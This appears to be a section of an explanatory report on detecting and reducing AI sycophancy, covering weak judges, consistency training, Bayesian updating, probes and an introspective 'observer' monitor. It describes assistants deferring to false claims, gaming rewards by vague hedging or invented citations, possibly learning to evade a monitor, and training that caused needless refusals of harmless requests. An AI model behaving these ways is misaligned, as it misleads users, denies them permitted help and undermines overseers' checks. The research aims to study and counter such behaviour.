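### How many true labels a weaker judge can save

Even if a weak judge can't be trusted with the reward, a developer might use it to measure how often the assistant goes along with false claims. But using its verdicts without correction can rank a better assistant below a worse one. Suppose a judge is right about 60 of 100 claims, each either true or false. One assistant is right about the same 60 and shares the judge's errors on the rest. A better assistant is right about those 60 and 20 more. Graded against the judge's verdicts, the first gets 100 points and the second 80. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that on true-or-false questions, if several models are right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes where it isn't, the judge ranks them in exactly the wrong order.

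Checking some answers against the truth can correct for this. The developer takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between the true score and the judge's score on a smaller, checked set:

estimated accuracy = average judge score + average of (true score − judge score)

The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased. The judge's contribution is to make it less noisy, so that fewer answers need checking. Dorner and colleagues show that for right-or-wrong scores, the judge can make each true label worth at most

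τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Their main theorem says that if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5. So τ is at most 2, and even an unlimited supply of free verdicts can save no more than half of the true labels.

Often the saving is much smaller. In the thousand-prompt example, the assistant that always agreed was right 90% of the time, and the judge's verdicts on its answers were correct 87% of the time, so the theorem applies. Here ρ² is about 0.18 and τ about 1.2, so using the judge would save at most 18% of the labels. In experiments with a general knowledge test and a chatbot test, Dorner and colleagues found that τ stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

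The limit covers methods that use randomly chosen answers to make an unbiased estimate of a model's average score. It doesn't apply if judging is substantially easier than answering, since the judge's verdicts can then be right more often than the assistant's answers. It also doesn't apply if the judge has information the assistant lacks and this makes its verdicts more accurate than the assistant's answers.

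The theorem doesn't cover training, because knowing an assistant's average accuracy doesn't tell a developer which of two replies to reward. A developer might find from the corrected average that the judge overrates the assistant by 10 points, but the judge could still prefer a reply with the wrong date, 1899, to one with the right date, 1889. Training on labels can also teach habits that carry over to unlabelled claims, and the theorem doesn't limit how far they carry over.

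The judge's bias depends on the model it is grading, so a correction worked out at the start of a training run may be wrong once the assistant has learned to write more persuasive answers. To track the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth, a developer would have to check a fresh sample of answers at each stage. Once the assistant is right more often than the judge, adding the judge's verdicts can at best halve the number of answers the developer has to check.

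## Penalizing deference without knowing the truth

A judge that doesn't know when the Eiffel Tower opened could still penalize an assistant for switching its answer from 1889 to 1899 because the user suggested it.

### Asking the question twice

The comparison takes three steps:

1. Ask the assistant a neutral question, such as "When did the Eiffel Tower open?", and keep the answer.
2. Ask again with the user's claim added: "I think it was 1899. When did the Eiffel Tower open?"
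3. Penalize the second answer if it has moved from the first answer to the user's claim.

The neutral answer replaces a reference answer, so the judge only has to tell whether two answers agree. The table shows the results for an assistant that always agrees with the user. If the assistant doesn't know the date, it believes the tower opened in 1899.

| | The user is wrong (1899) | The user is right (1889) |
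|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows the date | Switches from 1889 to 1899 and gets a deserved penalty | Says 1889 both times and gets no penalty |
| The assistant doesn't know the date | Says 1899 both times, so the judge misses the error | Switches from 1899 to 1889 and gets a penalty for a right answer |

The comparison detects deference, but it misses false claims that the assistant would have made anyway, and it penalizes the assistant when a user's true claim corrects its answer. The second error could be common because users are often right. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 prompts, the assistant by itself would answer wrongly on 90 of the 900 true claims and would assert 30 of the 100 false ones.

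| What the assistant does | Right answers | Penalties for switching |
|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the user | 900 | 160 |
| Always keeps its neutral answer | 880 | 0 |
| Takes the user's word only when it doesn't know | 970 | 90 |

The assistant that never switches avoids every penalty but is right less often than the one that always agrees. The most accurate assistant gets 90 penalties, all for accepting true claims. Real assistants can't identify exactly where their knowledge is lacking, but Guo and colleagues found that models switch more readily when their own answers vary.

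Answers also vary by chance, so one neutral answer isn't enough. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) accounts for this in its comparison, which uses ethical dilemmas posted online. The researchers asked about each dilemma in three neutral wordings, five times each, and kept it only if every wording produced the same answer at least four times out of five. They then added the opposite opinion and counted the assistant as sycophantic if it adopted that opinion in at least four of five new answers. This excludes most accidental switches, but it also excludes dilemmas on which the assistant was unsure.

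A developer also needs a version of the prompt without the claim. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that for some biases it isn't obvious how to write one. "Why did Paris wait until 1899 to open the Eiffel Tower?" is hard to rewrite because the question makes no sense without the date. The developer would have to ask for the opening date separately, then have the judge check whether the reply to the original question relies on a different date.

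An assistant might also learn to avoid the penalty by being vague. "It opened in the late nineteenth century" fits both dates, so a judge would see no switch.

### Training for the same answer

Consistency training avoids the problem of vague answers by teaching the assistant to give the answer it would have given without the user's suggestion. In the 2024 version, the developer records the assistant's answers to neutral questions, adds a misleading cue to each question, and trains the assistant to give the recorded answer anyway. This doesn't require an answer key. Training against one kind of bias also reduced eight other kinds.

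Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared that method with two others. One trains the assistant's activations, the internal values it computes while reading, to match those it had on the neutral question. It minimizes the average of

‖h(prompt with claim) − h₀(neutral prompt)‖²

over the model's layers and the words at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Here h is the current activation and h₀ is the original model's, which stays fixed. The other method uses DPO to make the neutral answer more likely and the answer given under the user's influence less likely, so it comes closest to a penalty for switching.

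The researchers trained the models on multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong option, then tested them on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Before training | Same answer | Same activations | DPO |
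|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49 / 61 | 62 / 62 | 64 / 59 | 72 / 61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 / 77 | 80 / 79 | 82 / 78 | 72 / 77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 / 66 | 74 / 66 | 73 / 67 | 66 / 65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 / 81 | 80 / 82 | 80 / 83 | 73 / 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 90 | 89 / 89 | 87 / 88 | 73 / 90 |

Training models to give the same answer helped all of them with little loss of accuracy, although Gemini, the strongest, improved by only 3 points. DPO, which directly penalizes the switched answer, worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

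Another experiment suggests how much sycophancy would remain if consistency training worked perfectly. As Gemma 2 2B read a prompt containing a wrong suggestion, Irpan and colleagues replaced its activations with those from the neutral prompt. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time. Ignorance alone would explain about as many errors as the remaining 14%. The model gets 39% of neutral questions wrong, so if those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any particular one 13% of the time.

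The source of the neutral answers matters too. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90% to 66%. A developer whose judge is weaker than the assistant should therefore be wary of using the judge's answers as training targets.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the user's suggestion was always wrong, both in training and in the sycophancy test. An assistant could therefore score perfectly by contradicting every user, and its accuracy on neutral questions wouldn't reveal the problem. The researchers also needed an answer key to choose suggestions that were wrong, although the training target didn't depend on one.

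Irpan and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant information may learn to ignore too much. Something like this happened when they used the same method to make Gemini refuse disguised harmful requests. Training cut the success rate of attacks in one test from 68% to 3%, but on a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, the share that Gemini answered fell from 98% to 73%. The researchers had left out the usual training examples that prevent needless refusals, so a developer could probably reduce such refusals by including them. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be examples in which the user is right and the assistant should accept the correction.

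### What happens to useful corrections

Shapira and colleagues, who studied sycophancy as a form of updating, tested whether models that resist users also resist good information. They suggested answers to four recent commercial models and two small open ones, attributing each suggestion either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. The model had answered half the questions wrongly, and on those the suggestion was correct.

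Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks much less sycophantic by this measure, but it also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet adopted 98%. A sycophancy test with only false claims would credit Opus for resisting them but would not measure how often it rejected good corrections.

Models may differ this way simply because some are more confident in their first answers. To rule that out, the researchers also applied mitigations to individual models, including instructions that warned only about the user and, for the open models, direct changes to the activations. The mitigations reduced deference to the user but also made the models less responsive to trustworthy sources. The two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

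The researchers then looked for a cause inside the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they picked 1,000 of each model's billions of weights and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure, while general performance stayed close to the original. But the models also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they used different examples of sycophancy. This suggests that sycophancy and accepting claims from reliable sources depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

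None of these mitigations was consistency training, which may preserve useful corrections better or worse than they do. Still, the results make it risky to judge any penalty for switching only by how often the assistant resists false claims.

### How much a change of mind is warranted

A fairer penalty would depend on why the assistant changed its answer. Shapira and colleagues say a change is warranted if the available evidence supports it, whether or not the new answer is true. By this standard, an assistant isn't being sycophantic if it trusts a misprint in a reputable encyclopedia, but it may be if it adopts a user's lucky guess.

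Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move a belief. If *P(X)* is the probability of a claim before some evidence *E* arrives, the probability afterwards should be

P(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))]

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the tower opened in 1899, and the user mentions a guidebook that gives that date. The assistant estimates a 90% chance that the guidebook would print 1899 if that date were right and a 5% chance if it were wrong. The formula then gives 67%. If the user also says they believe the guidebook and the assistant raises its estimate to 95%, that estimate is 28 points higher than the guidebook justifies.

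Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used this idea in a test that needs no answer key. They asked each model for the probabilities in the formula and used them to calculate what its conclusion should have been. They also asked for its conclusion with the evidence alone, with a named third party's opinion added, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The third-party condition shows how much the model changes its conclusion when anyone expresses the opinion. Any further change when the opinion is the user's is specific to the user.

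Attributing an opinion to the user shifted the log-odds of GPT-4o mini's answer, log[p / (1 − p)], by 0.40 on average, enough to move a 50% estimate to about 60%. Attributing it to a third party produced a shift of 0.32, so only 0.08 depended on the opinion being the user's. In Llama 3.2 3B, a third party's opinion slightly lowered the estimate, while the user's raised it considerably. The tasks were predicting how conversations would end and judging morality and cultural norms, so these figures may not hold for factual claims.

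Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on conclusions that came close to Bayes' rule. With one method of asking for probabilities, the user-specific part of the shift fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model had mostly learned to follow other people too. The total shift still fell, from 1.16 to 0.78. With a second method, in which the researchers asked the same questions several times and used all the answers, the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77. A version trained with DPO reduced the total shift under both methods.

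A reward based on distance from Bayes' rule can also favour deference by accident. When a model had updated too little on the evidence, the user's opinion often pushed it closer to the answer calculated with Bayes' rule, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason.

Bayes' rule can't correct a false starting belief. An assistant that is certain the tower opened in 1899 can follow the rule perfectly and stay wrong. If the assistant's own estimates also determined its reward, it could learn to rate every user as highly reliable, which would make almost any agreement seem justified.

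Users can also present false evidence. In the single-message trials of *Why LLMs Give In*, citing several fabricated medical sources raised the rate at which models went along with a false claim from 2.0% to 3.1%. When the user challenged a correct answer the model had already given, the same kind of evidence lowered the rate from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the evidence more closely once they had committed to an answer. But the odds of giving in to a challenge were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson.

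A judge that excused every switch backed by a source would also excuse switches caused by fabricated sources. This could easily happen, because in the study by Shapira and colleagues, a user merely reporting that a lookup tool had returned an answer moved most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did.

### Reading what the assistant believes

Another approach is to look inside the assistant for signs that it doesn't believe what it tells the user. This could expose deference where a neutral question is hard to write, such as when the user's question presupposes the false claim.

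*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6 27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant but answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. In the sycophancy test, it sees a dilemma, the user's opinion and the assistant's reply, and predicts whether the assistant's conclusion would have changed if the user had offered no opinion. The correct answer comes from comparing that conclusion with the assistant's answers to the repeated neutral questions described earlier.

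The observer's average AUC was 0.907 across five tests, which also covered lying and cheating on coding tasks. Ordinary transcript monitoring by another model scored 0.828, and asking the assistant directly scored 0.776. The observer's gain on sycophancy was among its largest. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without the assistant's weights, scored 0.684 and 0.647. Sharing weights therefore seems to help, but the researchers leave open whether the observer reads hidden beliefs or just predicts the assistant's behaviour well.

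Moral dilemmas suit this test because a change in the assistant's verdict is visible without an answer key, but results on them may not carry over to facts. Baez and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect either factual or opinion sycophancy. In Gemma 3 12B, the probe trained on opinions detected factual sycophancy with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.70 and 0.91. Llama's factual probe detected opinion sycophancy with an AUC of only 0.61.

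How well detection carries over therefore depends on the model, and the observer was built on a different model from these two. A developer could include factual examples in the training data, since probes trained on both kinds of examples did about as well on facts as probes trained on facts alone. These probes read the activations after the assistant had replied, so they may have partly detected the assistant visibly backing down rather than a hidden belief.

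The observer's test for lies deals more closely with facts. The assistant answered multiple-choice science questions, and the researchers then added a harmful purpose, such as designing a weapon. They counted a reply as a lie if it differed from the assistant's usual answer, whether or not the usual answer was correct, so an assistant that sincerely held a false belief counted as honest. The observer did slightly worse on this test than the best alternative. The pressure in this test came from the harmful purpose rather than from a user's mistaken claim.

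Irpan and colleagues cite an earlier method, by Papadatos and Freedman, that uses such a detector in training, lowering the reward when a probe detects sycophancy. But *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. A developer could still use the observer to check an assistant trained some other way.

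### Rewarding caution the judge can see

When the assistant and the judge share a misconception, a cautious reply can still help the user. An assistant that says "I haven't checked the 1899 date, and my explanation depends on it" gives the user a reason to look up the date. The judge can see this warning without knowing whether the date is correct, so it could reward the assistant for flagging an unverified premise.

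Stated uncertainty may help. Atwell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on a model's sycophantic explanations when they could see the model's confidence. Vague caution may not have this effect, since the mixed replies in *Pushback in a Haystack* could leave readers' misconceptions in place.

If every warning earns a point, the assistant can earn all 1,000 points by adding the same warning to every reply. Users would soon learn to ignore it, including the 100 who were wrong. Penalizing unnecessary warnings would help, but the judge would then have to know which ones were unnecessary. Blanket hedging also misleads people about settled questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

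A developer could instead have the assistant state the probability *p* that the user's claim is true, and score it with a rule based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An assistant that always said 50% would score 0.75, and one that knew every answer would score 1. But if *y* comes from a judge that doesn't know the truth, the rule rewards the assistant for predicting the judge's verdict. On unfamiliar topics, the judge in the earlier example accepted 75% of false claims. An assistant that knew such a claim was false and gave it a probability of zero would score 0.25 on average, while one that gave it 75% would score 0.81.

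The assistant's own neutral answers could supply *y* instead. If it says 1899 in one of ten neutral runs, *y* is 0.1. Giving 1899 a 10% probability then earns the full reward, while hedging at 50% earns 0.84, so hedging on everything no longer earns the highest reward. The observer's training included a similar reward, which scored its predictions against how often a behaviour appeared in ten of the assistant's replies. Together with training on multiple-choice questions, this raised the observer's average AUC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering. This suggests that a model can learn from such a reward, though the observer was predicting the assistant's behaviour, not judging facts. For factual claims, the rule would still give the full reward to an assistant that is consistently and confidently wrong, and it would discourage the assistant from learning from a user who is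 right.

Rewarding citations gives the judge something it can check, provided it opens the source. If it rewards any citation without checking, the assistant can earn the reward by inventing a reference or citing a real one that doesn't support the claim. The models in the study by Shapira and colleagues followed false claims far more often when the prompt attributed them to an apparently credible source, and such sources may influence a judge just as much.

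Whichever kind of caution a developer rewards, they can test whether the assistant uses it selectively on a set of claims verified as true or false. If it flags 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones, its warnings don't help users tell them apart. A warning is a reason to check the date if the assistant flags 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones.
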